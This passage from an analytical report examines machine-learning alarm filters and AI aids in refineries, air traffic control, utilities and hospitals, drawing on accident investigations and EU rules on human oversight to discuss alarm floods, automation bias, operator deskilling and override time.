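Emerson (2026), which sells the software the refinery used, claims a much larger reduction at the Petromidia refinery in Romania, from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000. The software ranked the most frequent, long-standing and repeating alarms. Engineers checked each proposed change against past plant data before adjusting alarm limits, priorities and suppression rules. Emerson does not describe a machine-learning filter between the alarms and the operators.

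Each operator at the refinery now gets about 3.5 alarms every ten minutes, down from a rate about 40 times higher. Emerson says this is within recommended limits, but the limit given in its own press release for steady operation is one alarm every ten minutes. The current rate meets only EEMUA's limit of ten, which applies during upsets.

A drop in the number of alarms doesn't show whether operators respond better. Suppressing an alarm lowers the count as much as repairing the faulty sensor behind it. Emerson doesn't say how much of its reduction came from suppression, and neither company reports whether crews missed fewer real problems afterwards. Lloyd's Register warns that changing alarm settings before fixing the process can hide the underlying fault.

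These projects also set a baseline for learned filters. A filter that halved the alarms on an unrepaired cruise ship would reduce them about as much as the crew's repairs did, but it would leave the sensors broken. A buyer should therefore ask how much a filter helps after engineers have dealt with the ten worst alarms.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

In air traffic control, software projects the paths of aircraft and raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two will soon come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five control facilities. It recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond and whether the aircraft came closer than the required separation.

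Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that controllers showed no sign of a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people exposed to false alarms learn to ignore true ones.

Laboratory experiments usually find that people comply with alerts less as false alerts become more common. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, student pilots did this with traffic alerts, and they got better at their simulated flying task because ignoring the alerts freed attention for it. An air traffic controller gains much less by ignoring an alert, since watching the aircraft is already her job and the evidence is on her screen.

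Controllers also often act before the alert. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, using radar data and voice recordings. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they responded before the alert. Distrust of the alert could not have delayed those responses, so only the remaining third can show whether controllers still act on an alert when they have not already seen the problem.

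| Type of alert | Alerts that got no response, en route | Alerts that got no response, near airports | Estimated share of nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between aircraft | 62% | 44% | 81–87% |
| Aircraft too low | 91% | 61% | 87–97% |

None of the unanswered alerts in the sample led to an operational error. Many were so brief that the controller must have acted already or the conflict had resolved itself. The estimates of nuisance alerts are higher than Wickens and colleagues' 47% because they include alerts that are true but unnecessary, such as an alert about a real conflict when the controller has just turned one of the aircraft away.

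The two studies may not be independent. Both covered five en-route facilities, and Wickens commented on Allendoerfer and colleagues' analysis. Comparing facilities is also a weak way to detect a cry-wolf effect, because there were only five and they differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many nuisance alerts could make controllers less responsive. The Administration had requested their study after incidents in which controllers appeared not to respond properly.

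*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines 315 conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace. It argues that controllers could come to disregard the system if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as its other warnings.

The American results suggest that skilled operators may be able to tolerate false alerts, but only if they keep watching the underlying process. An operator in a highly automated plant may look closely at a pump only when an alarm sounds, so if a filter hides the alarm, she may not check the pump.

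They also show how easily a manager could misread the record of a machine-learning aid. If operators leave 62% of alerts unanswered, they may distrust the aid, or they may equally have dealt with the problems already. The manager can tell which only by comparing the time of each action with the time of the alert.

### Honeywell's assistant at two oil companies

Honeywell, a maker of control systems, released its Experion Operations Assistant in 2026 after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), the assistant made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms would normally have occurred. Honeywell's brochure describes a display of scheduled activities and possible anomalies, and a panel that gathers the readings relevant to an alarm and its effects upstream and downstream.

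TotalEnergies tried the assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks into lighter products and solid coke. A drop in steam pressure there can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. With enough warning, operators can cut steam to less important equipment first.

Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that Honeywell's AI assistant warned operators of five pressure drops, on average 12 minutes ahead. By June 2026, Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the TotalEnergies refinery, was putting the warning time at 10 to 18 minutes. In Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), he says that operators had acted on at least two of the warnings. He also says that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or that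 it nearly doubled.

A model that caught all five pressure drops in the period would give five correct warnings, but so would one that caught five, missed 15 and gave 50 false warnings. Klein's two cases show that operators were willing to act on warnings, but nobody can calculate how often they complied without knowing how many warnings they ignored.

The refinery tried two other predictions, each with a reported accuracy of about 75%. One predicted when the drums that collect coke would be full, but the refinery dropped it because when to switch drums depends on conditions outside the model. The other predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, and Klein considered it promising because it matched operators' experience. Operators have time to check the cleaning forecast, since the tubes are cleaned every 28 to 30 days, whereas the steam warning has to be right within minutes.

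Chevron's engineers wanted a model to advise operators on the best response to each alarm, based on five to ten years of operators' actions and their results. In Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge*, the Chevron engineer Amit Jain says that machine learning alone gave "a lot of hallucinations". An operator who opens a valve just after an alarm may be reacting to something else in the plant, and the model could not separate such actions from responses to the alarm.

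Chevron and Honeywell therefore mapped how the equipment, controls and safety procedures are connected, and combined the map with the learned model. A person now checks each recommended response before it appears on operators' consoles. TotalEnergies checks similar guidance for more than 300 measurement points in the same way.

When an engineer checks advice beforehand, the operator doesn't have to assess it for the first time during a flood of alarms. The engineer can spend an hour on one recommendation and consult the plant's drawings. But she approves a response to an alarm without knowing the particular situation in which it will sound. In the earlier example of the stuck cooling valve, she might reasonably have approved "open the bypass" for a failed valve, and the advice would still have appeared while the pump was losing its oil.

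### Public projects in power and water

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a U.S. government energy laboratory, is developing an alarm tool called SEA-IT for power-grid control rooms. The idea goes back to *eGridGPT* (2024), which proposed that a language model should analyse procedures and suggest actions, and that a physics-based simulation of the grid should test those actions. SEA-IT runs its model on the user's own site, because grid companies' security rules discourage cloud services.

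In *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), the project's engineering lead says that confidentiality agreements keep grid data from developers who need it to train models, and that models may encounter extreme events their training did not include. The slides include no results from operators or on the tool's accuracy.

Northumbrian Water, in the north-east of England, leads a project called Smart Alarm Management. Its control-room operators each handle about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200, according to *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning* by Softwire, the software company building the system. Machine learning will group alarms by cause and rank them, so that 20 alarms from one burst pipe become a single item. A language model will then add background and recommend an action.

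An early trial on Northumbrian Water's data reduced the number of items by 75%. At the average rate, an operator would see about 11 an hour instead of 45. But each item would take longer to read than a single alarm, and a wrong grouping could hide an unrelated fault under the heading of a burst pipe. Northumbrian Water repeated the 75% figure when it announced £1.6 million of public innovation funding, but neither company says how many alarms the trial grouped wrongly. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reported in November 2026 that the partners had finished the design and the development plan, so the full tool has no operating record yet.

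Southern Water uses machine-learning software from the company StormHarvester to raise alerts about its sewage pumping stations. The software learns each station's normal pumping pattern and takes local rainfall into account, so a high water level in a storm does not raise an alert. In one case it flagged a pump that was running longer than usual, and the crew found a damaged impeller and a blockage of rags and a brick.

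Smart Water Magazine's *Turning an alarm flood into actionable alerts*, a promotional article, reports that about 88% of the system's alerts now lead to a confirmed problem. If so, operators have good reason to act on them. But a stricter alert threshold would also raise this percentage, and the article does not give the number of pump failures that occurred without an alert. Operators therefore cannot tell from the article how far to rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that a pump is sound.

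| Aid | Source of the result | Published result | False warnings | Misses | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell's assistant, TotalEnergies | Refinery's engineers, at Honeywell's conferences | Five pressure drops forecast; at least two warnings acted on | No | No | No |
| Honeywell's alarm advice, Chevron | Chevron and Honeywell | A library of approved responses | No | No | No |
| SEA-IT, power grid | The laboratory | None | No | No | No |
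| Smart Alarm Management, water | Developer and water company | 75% fewer items in an early trial | No | No | No |
| StormHarvester, Southern Water | Promotional article | 88% of alerts confirmed | About 12% of alerts | No | No |

Plants have difficulty counting false warnings because a warning that the operator acts on successfully leaves the same record as a false one. To avoid this problem, an engineer can first run the model for several months without showing its output to operators. The engineer can then easily calculate how often pressure drops occur with and without a preceding warning. After the model goes live, the control system can record whether the operator accepted, ignored or reversed each piece of advice.

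### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have published much better measurements of alerts based on machine learning. Many American hospitals use software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from routine records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

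The model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Many hospitals had adopted the model before this independent test.

In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Katharine Henry and colleagues at Johns Hopkins report that TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. A companion study found lower mortality among patients whose alerts a clinician had confirmed within three hours. That comparison was not randomised, and clinicians may confirm promptly when the diagnosis is already fairly clear. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company that sells the system.

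Plants could publish the same kinds of counts, but collecting them would take longer. A large hospital sees thousands of sepsis cases in a few years, and each patient's record helps researchers identify the cases the model missed. A refinery may have a handful of serious upsets in that time, each with a different cause. Clinicians can also examine the patient, and often have more time than the few minutes before a compressor trips. Good results with sepsis would therefore not carry over to a control room, although the 67% miss rate is a strong reason to test a supplier's model independently.

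### Whether operators keep their skill

An operator can reject bad advice only if she can diagnose the plant without it. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this ability may decline. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest, which tend to be the hardest, to the operator. She then takes over only when something unusual has happened, so she gets less practice than she would in a manual plant.

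Bainbridge argued that operators who seldom control a process by hand lose both physical skill and knowledge. They make coarser adjustments and have to wait for feedback on each one. They also recall less about how the process behaves, because people retain such knowledge by using it, and they may not know the plant's current state when they take over from the automation. On this argument, the most reliable systems can require the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

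In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

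Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks, which suggests that attention during automated flight may matter as well as hours of manual practice. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, so the study could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. The pattern is still discouraging for language-model summaries, because diagnosing a fault is much more like the tasks the pilots found difficult than like holding an aircraft steady.

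During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four clinics introduced it.

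| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma detected |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes this kind of decline as consistent with losing skill through less practice.

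Critics point out that the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the clinics introduced AI. The table supports this objection. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, 74% more than before, and hurried or tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before the clinics had AI. Loss of unaided skill does not easily explain that, because the doctors had AI assistance in those examinations. A heavier workload or a group of patients with fewer adenomas could explain both declines.

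Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, rather than having lost the ability to recognise adenomas after only three months. If so, a few weeks without the software might restore their attention. Researchers could test this by following the same doctors after the clinics withdrew the AI.

Vaishya and Vaish propose that trainee surgeons regularly diagnose and plan treatment without AI, then compare their answers with the software's and explain any disagreement. They also point to aviation, where the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills. A plant could similarly use its simulator to have each operator diagnose a few unfamiliar faults without its AI aid once or twice a year. Instructors would compare each operator's results with her earlier ones. A control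 group that had never used the aid would help show whether any decline came from relying on it, or from harder faults or ordinary forgetting.

New operators may need such exercises most. Klein says that the alarm guidance at Port Arthur is especially valuable to them, since experienced operators can often anticipate an alarm. But experienced operators learned to do this by working through upsets without the guidance. Bainbridge noticed the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the first automated plants with skills that their successors would not have. Chevron is recording its experienced operators' knowledge before they retire and relies on people to approve the resulting advice, but in twenty years the people approving it may have learned the plant from the advice itself.

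## Accident investigations and the rules now in force

After a serious accident, investigators can obtain alarm logs, voice recordings and interviews that companies otherwise keep private. From these they can establish what the alarm system showed, what the operators did and how much time they had. In four of the five accidents below, the alarms followed written rules; the fifth, a car crash, involved a learned system. The older cases are still relevant because a learned filter can bury, hide or delay an alarm just as a written rule can.

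### Serious alarms among trivial ones

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, and the excess passed into the flare system, which burns waste gas and could not carry so much liquid. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

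In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to *Better Alarm Handling*, a guidance sheet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Most of the plant's alarms had high priority, so the priorities did little to help the operators choose among them. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

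Filtering alone would not have solved this, because hiding 90% of the 275 alarms would still have left about 28 in 11 minutes, which counts as a flood. An anomaly detector looks more promising, because a vessel should not fill while its outlet valve reads open. But a language model that treated the valve's reported position as correct would have repeated the error in its summary. A model trained on operators' past responses might also have advised them to keep the unit running, because operators recover from most upsets without a shutdown, so the training data would contain few examples of stopping early.

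The accident on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows how a serious alarm can look like a nuisance. On 23 March 2019 the ship lost all power in a storm off the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people on board, and it drifted close to the rocks before engineers restored enough power to move away. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority found that the engines had shut down because they had too little lubricating oil, which moved away from the pumps' intakes as the ship rolled.

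Low-oil alarms had sounded that morning and cleared within seconds. On a ship where the engine room may receive thousands of alarms a day, an engineer has good reason to attribute such an alarm to waves disturbing the sensor. A delay timer would probably have removed many of these alarms, and a filter trained on old logs might have hidden them too. The pattern was a better clue than any single alarm, because brief low-oil alarms on several engines in heavy seas suggest that the oil level leaves no margin for a larger roll. Software that groups alarms could show that pattern as a single item, provided that no earlier stage has discarded the brief alarms as noise.

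After the power failed, many more alarms sounded at once, most of them triggered by consequences of the failure. A machine-learning tool that ranked alarms only during this surge would have started hours too late. Ranking alarms would have been more useful that morning, when the engineers still had time to add oil.

### Alarm software that failed silently

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, a software fault stalled the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The control-room screens still worked, but they did not show that new alarms would no longer appear. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees. The failures eventually led to a blackout that left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, published after the task force's interim findings.

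The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs what the operators could have known during that time.

| Time | Event | Response in FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | An operator dismisses a neighbouring company's report of it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | None |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | None |
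| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line fails for good | The neighbouring company reports it, and an operator checks the switches |
| 15:42 | – | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |

The operators had plenty of evidence from outside their alarm system, including calls about possible line failures from another FirstEnergy control centre, a nuclear plant, a neighbouring company and two regional grid organisations. They did not connect these calls, and they did not use their other measurements because they did not know they needed them.

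Signal detection theory helps explain this mistake. When an alarm system rarely misses a problem, an operator is right to demand strong evidence before concluding that something is wrong without an alarm. Once the alarm program has stopped, the absence of an alarm tells her nothing, and a single credible phone call may justify a response. The operators in Ohio apparently still trusted the screen as much as they had reason to that morning, before the program stopped.

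FirstEnergy's computer staff began working on the servers at 14:54 and finished restarting the main one at 15:08. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that the staff told the operators about the work or the restart. The company later said that its computer staff did not know the alarm program was down until 15:42. Each group therefore lacked worrying information that the other had.

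A learned filter makes this kind of failure harder to notice. Suppose that alarms arrive independently at an average of one every ten minutes. The chance that none arrives in the 88 minutes from 14:14 to 15:42 is *e*⁻⁸·⁸, or about 1 in 6,600, so an attentive operator should find such a long silence suspicious. If a filter hides 90% of the alarms, the chance rises to *e*⁻⁰·⁸⁸, or 41%, and the silence gives her no reason to suspect a fault. Engineers can deal with this by sending a test alarm through the whole system every few minutes and sounding a separate alarm if it fails to arrive. The test shows only that the filter is running. To find out whether it has begun to hide important alarms, they would also have to send it realistic examples of those alarms.

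Forecasting would have helped little with the first failure. The Harding–Chamberlin line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree, so a model built to detect overloads would not have flagged it. The other two lines were at 88% and 93%, still within their limits. Pilots who flew over the company's lines that spring noted fewer overgrown trees than in earlier years. This suggests that inspectors could not judge the clearance from the air, and a model trained on their notes would have made the same error.

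The regional coordinator, MISO, had the opposite problem. Its computers received signals that the Harding–Chamberlin line had disconnected, but its software showed them as changes in individual switches. MISO's operators did not realise the line was out until they reviewed the log that evening. Software that combined the signals into the message "this line is out" would have been valuable, and a few written rules could have produced that message.

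FirstEnergy said its operators had discovered the loss of this line during a call from MISO at 15:36. Investigators found nothing in the logs or transcripts to support this claim. A record of what each operator's screen showed at the time could have settled the question.

NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, objected to treating the alarm program as a cause. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This shifts attention from the software fault to the company, which had no reliable way of telling its operators about the fault and would still have lacked one with a better alarm program.

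### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air-accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes a clear case of a filter that hid an alarm when the danger was greatest.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The computers of this aircraft, an Airbus A330, normally prevent a stall whatever the pilot does. At 02:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off, leaving the pilots with a spoken "stall" warning instead. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its limits for safe flight.

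The warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so the designers made the computers reject the angle readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. When the computers reject all the readings, the warning stops.

In the stall, the angle of attack reached about 40 degrees and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The computers rejected the readings, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. An operator who judged her actions by the warning would have concluded that raising the nose was correct.

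This filter did not cause the stall, and better logic might not have saved the aircraft. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thinks the intermittent warning made it harder for him to understand the situation, but that by then it was doubtless too late to recover.

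The reason the pilots did not respond during those 54 seconds is less certain. A few brief stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have made them doubt the later one. Crews in earlier incidents had taken such warnings for false alarms, and BEA believes other crews could easily do the same. These two pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. The screen showed no valid speed limits, so they had no visual sign to confirm the warning they heard.

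The crew may also have followed the flight director, which shows green bars on the main display that indicate how to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times without the crew doing anything, and investigators think the crew may have taken each return as a sign that the guidance was valid again. During the stall warning, the bars could have led the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up. This looks like automation bias, but the evidence is indirect because the flight recorder did not store the bars' positions and investigators had to reconstruct them.

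The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and the messages replaced each other quickly. The messages could all be true and still leave out the fact the crew needed to find the right procedure, as in the invented ship summary that left out the bilge alarm. The false speeds lasted no more than 61 seconds on any display, so the original fault had cleared more than three minutes before the crash. The crew never worked out what had happened.

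A language model could have produced a one-sentence explanation of the cause, but its usefulness would have depended on when it appeared and how much attention it required. BEA found that reading the messages took time and mental effort away from watching the flight path. A short spoken message might have interfered less with flying, though the cockpit was already noisy.

The investigators recommended that Europe's aviation regulator review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. They also recommended a dedicated message for this kind of fault and a review of whether the crew should have to switch the flight director back on themselves. The stall warning recommendation is the most important for learned systems. To avoid a false alarm, a filter may discard readings unlike its training data. If its display still looks normal, the operator will assume nothing is wrong. The display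 needs a third state, such as "cannot assess", which stays visible until the readings are usable again.

### A learned system that waited before acting

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, supervised by a safety driver who had been watching a video on her phone. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board described the car's decisions in its 2019 report on the collision.

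| Seconds before impact | What the car's software did | Alert to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | None |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay | None |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay and began to slow the car | A sound |

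Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The learned system was therefore uncertain for more than four seconds, and the driver saw no sign of this uncertainty.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the car often detected dangers that did not exist, and needless emergency braking can also cause accidents. During that second, the software checked its conclusion. The driver was supposed to take over if necessary, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

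The car was travelling at about 19.4 metres a second, so 1.2 seconds before impact it was 23 metres from the pedestrian. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed 27 metres to stop. With immediate automatic braking, the car would still have hit her, but at about 7 metres a second (16 miles an hour) if the brakes had reached full force at once. An alert at that moment would have achieved almost nothing, because the driver would have needed most of the remaining time to look up and react.

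At 5.6 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle and did not predict a collision. An alert at that moment could have given the driver enough time to brake. If she had taken two seconds to react, the car would have been about 70 metres from Herzberg when she began braking. But alerting her to every vehicle the software detected would have produced many false alarms, and she might have learned to ignore them. The engineers would have needed either a better perception system or a rule that made the car slow down while its classification was uncertain.

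The Safety Board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for weak safety management and for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had spent many uneventful hours in a car that usually drove itself correctly, and laboratory volunteers stop checking the automation under the same condition.

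No official investigation published by October 2026 is known to have found that a learned alarm filter or a language-model summary contributed to an accident in a control room. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few plants use them, serious accidents are rare, and investigators may not be able to tell that a filter hid an alarm unless the plant stored the unfiltered log.

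### From one accident to a general risk

An accident report can prove that a failure is possible and explain how it happens. The Air France 447 accident in 2009 showed that a crew can need a stall warning at a measured speed below 60 knots, which an engineer might previously have assumed would never happen. One well-documented case is enough to justify an inexpensive change, such as adding a message that the warning is unavailable.

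An accident investigation cannot show how often the failure it examines occurs. Suppose that operators at many plants together face 1,000 alarm floods a year, find the important alarm in 990 of them and recover from nine of the other ten. Investigators then study only the one that ended in an explosion, so they learn nothing about the 990 in which the alarms helped. Investigations also miss the benefits of filters. The 60-knot rule, which suppresses stall warnings when measured airspeed is below 60 knots, may have prevented many false warnings, but a prevented false warning does not lead to an investigation.

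Investigators also know which alarm mattered, unlike the operators at the time. At Milford Haven, the relevant alarms are easy to pick out once the broken pipe has been found. A test of whether a learned filter would have helped in an old accident must give the filter only the data available at the time, and must also run it on ordinary days to count its false alarms.

The BEA partly overcame these limits by examining earlier flights in which the airspeed readings had failed. Those crews survived, although many doubted the stall warning or did not use the right procedure. Airlines and authorities had concentrated on replacing the airspeed probes because none of those flights had deviated seriously from its path. A plant can examine its near misses in the same way to find out, before an accident, whether operators respond as the designers expected.

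### Rules on hiding alarms

The alarm standards permit plants to hide alarms and set conditions for doing so. ISA-18.2 distinguishes three ways.

| Method | Who or what hides the alarm | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | The operator, temporarily | A time limit, after which the alarm returns |
| Suppression by design | Logic that responds to the state of the plant | Engineers review and document the logic in advance |
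| Out of service | Staff, usually for maintenance | Authorisation, and a record of the reason |

In each case, operators need to be able to see which alarms the system is hiding. EEMUA 191 gives similar advice on shelving and on logic that suppresses alarms. Neither document is law, but regulators and courts can treat them as evidence of good practice, and a company whose plant departs from them may have to explain why.

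A trained model that filters alarms fits most closely under suppression by design, but that safeguard depends on an engineer being able to state in advance when each alarm will be hidden. The engineer can document the model's training data, the alarms it may hide and the tests it passed, but may still be unable to list those conditions. A cautious plant could let the model hide only alarms that the review team has already approved for suppression, and could make every hidden alarm return after a time limit, as if an operator had shelved it. Retraining the model would need the same review as changing a written rule.

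NUREG-0700, the guidelines that U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control-room designs, says that designers should remove an alarm completely only when it has no significance for operators at that time. Operators should be able to call up alarms that are merely suppressed. The guidelines also call for a prompt indication when the alarm system itself fails, which FirstEnergy's control room lacked in 2003. Applicants may propose another approach.

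These rules came from experience with fixed logic. They deal more with access to hidden alarms than with whether an operator will open the list during an upset. In laboratory studies, people checked less once they had another task, so a plant can satisfy the rule even if its operators seldom use the list.

### What European law expects of the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal statement about human oversight. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, providers must enable those people to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The people overseeing the system must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and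 to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, so an alarm filter installed in 2026 could remain exempt for years.

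If the five accidents happened in the EU after those dates, whether Article 14 covered them would depend on the industry, despite the article's general wording. The Act lists safety components used in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies and road traffic. A learned alarm system in a grid control room could qualify, although its supplier might argue that it only sorts information and is therefore merely preparatory. Refineries are not on that list, so a refinery's alarm filter would probably come under the Act only as part of a regulated product. Aircraft, ships' equipment and cars have separate safety laws, and the Act's main effect on them is that lawmakers must take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws.

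The rules are most complicated for machinery. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about those decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to correct the machine at all times. But an alarm filter that only informs the operator may not count as carrying out a safety function, even though the operator will act on what it shows. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, lawmakers debated whether the AI Act should apply to machinery directly or whether machinery should meet AI requirements through machinery law. Manufacturers therefore have to check the amended texts of both laws before they assume that Article 14 of the AI Act binds them.

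EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published more detailed guidance in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which separates systems that assist a person from those that work with a person as a team. EASA asks developers to define the conditions the system is meant for, monitor whether inputs stay within them, and give users the information they need to correct an unsafe situation in time. These measures come close to the third display state that the stall warning lacked. The guidance is not binding, and EASA began consulting on formal specifications in late 2025.

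### Whether the operator has time to override

Article 14 sets no time limit for an override, but in a plant the operator has to notice a problem, doubt the system, find other evidence, choose an action and carry it out before the harm occurs. If those steps take longer than the time available, she cannot use her legal power to override the system.

In the Uber crash, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to respond after the software recognised the danger. No evidence suggests that a person can assess and override a learned system in that time, even while watching the road. The crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft left its safe range, and just over four minutes before it hit the sea. They had the authority and the controls to recover but did not recognise the stall.

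Minutes may be enough when the advice is correct and the remedy is simple. In the formaldehyde simulator, aided students corrected the nitrogen-supply fault in under three minutes on average, but they took longer to correct the harder cooling fault than the eleven minutes available in the stuck-valve example. Those trials did not require students to detect persistently wrong advice, which would presumably take even longer. In the vehicle experiment, people often failed to reject a wrong plan even with a correct map and up to a minute to decide.

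More time does not guarantee a correct override either. After the first line failed, FirstEnergy's operators had an hour before the blackout became hard to stop. They had several independent sources of information and full authority to act, but they saw no reason to doubt a screen that showed no alarms.

The evidence also suggests that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it. A reminder did not stop the pilots in the fire experiment from shutting down the engine, and a warning alone protected the Berlin students much less than experiencing the aid's misses did. Describing automation bias in the manual might satisfy an inspector without changing what operators do.

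An operator who uses the power to stop an AI system could face a flood of alarms if that system is an alarm filter. At Milford Haven, switching off such a filter would have left the operator with 275 alarms to read in 11 minutes. A safe stop would switch to a simpler arrangement, such as the high-priority alarms from the last review and the ordinary suppression rules, and clearly notify the operator that the learned part is off.

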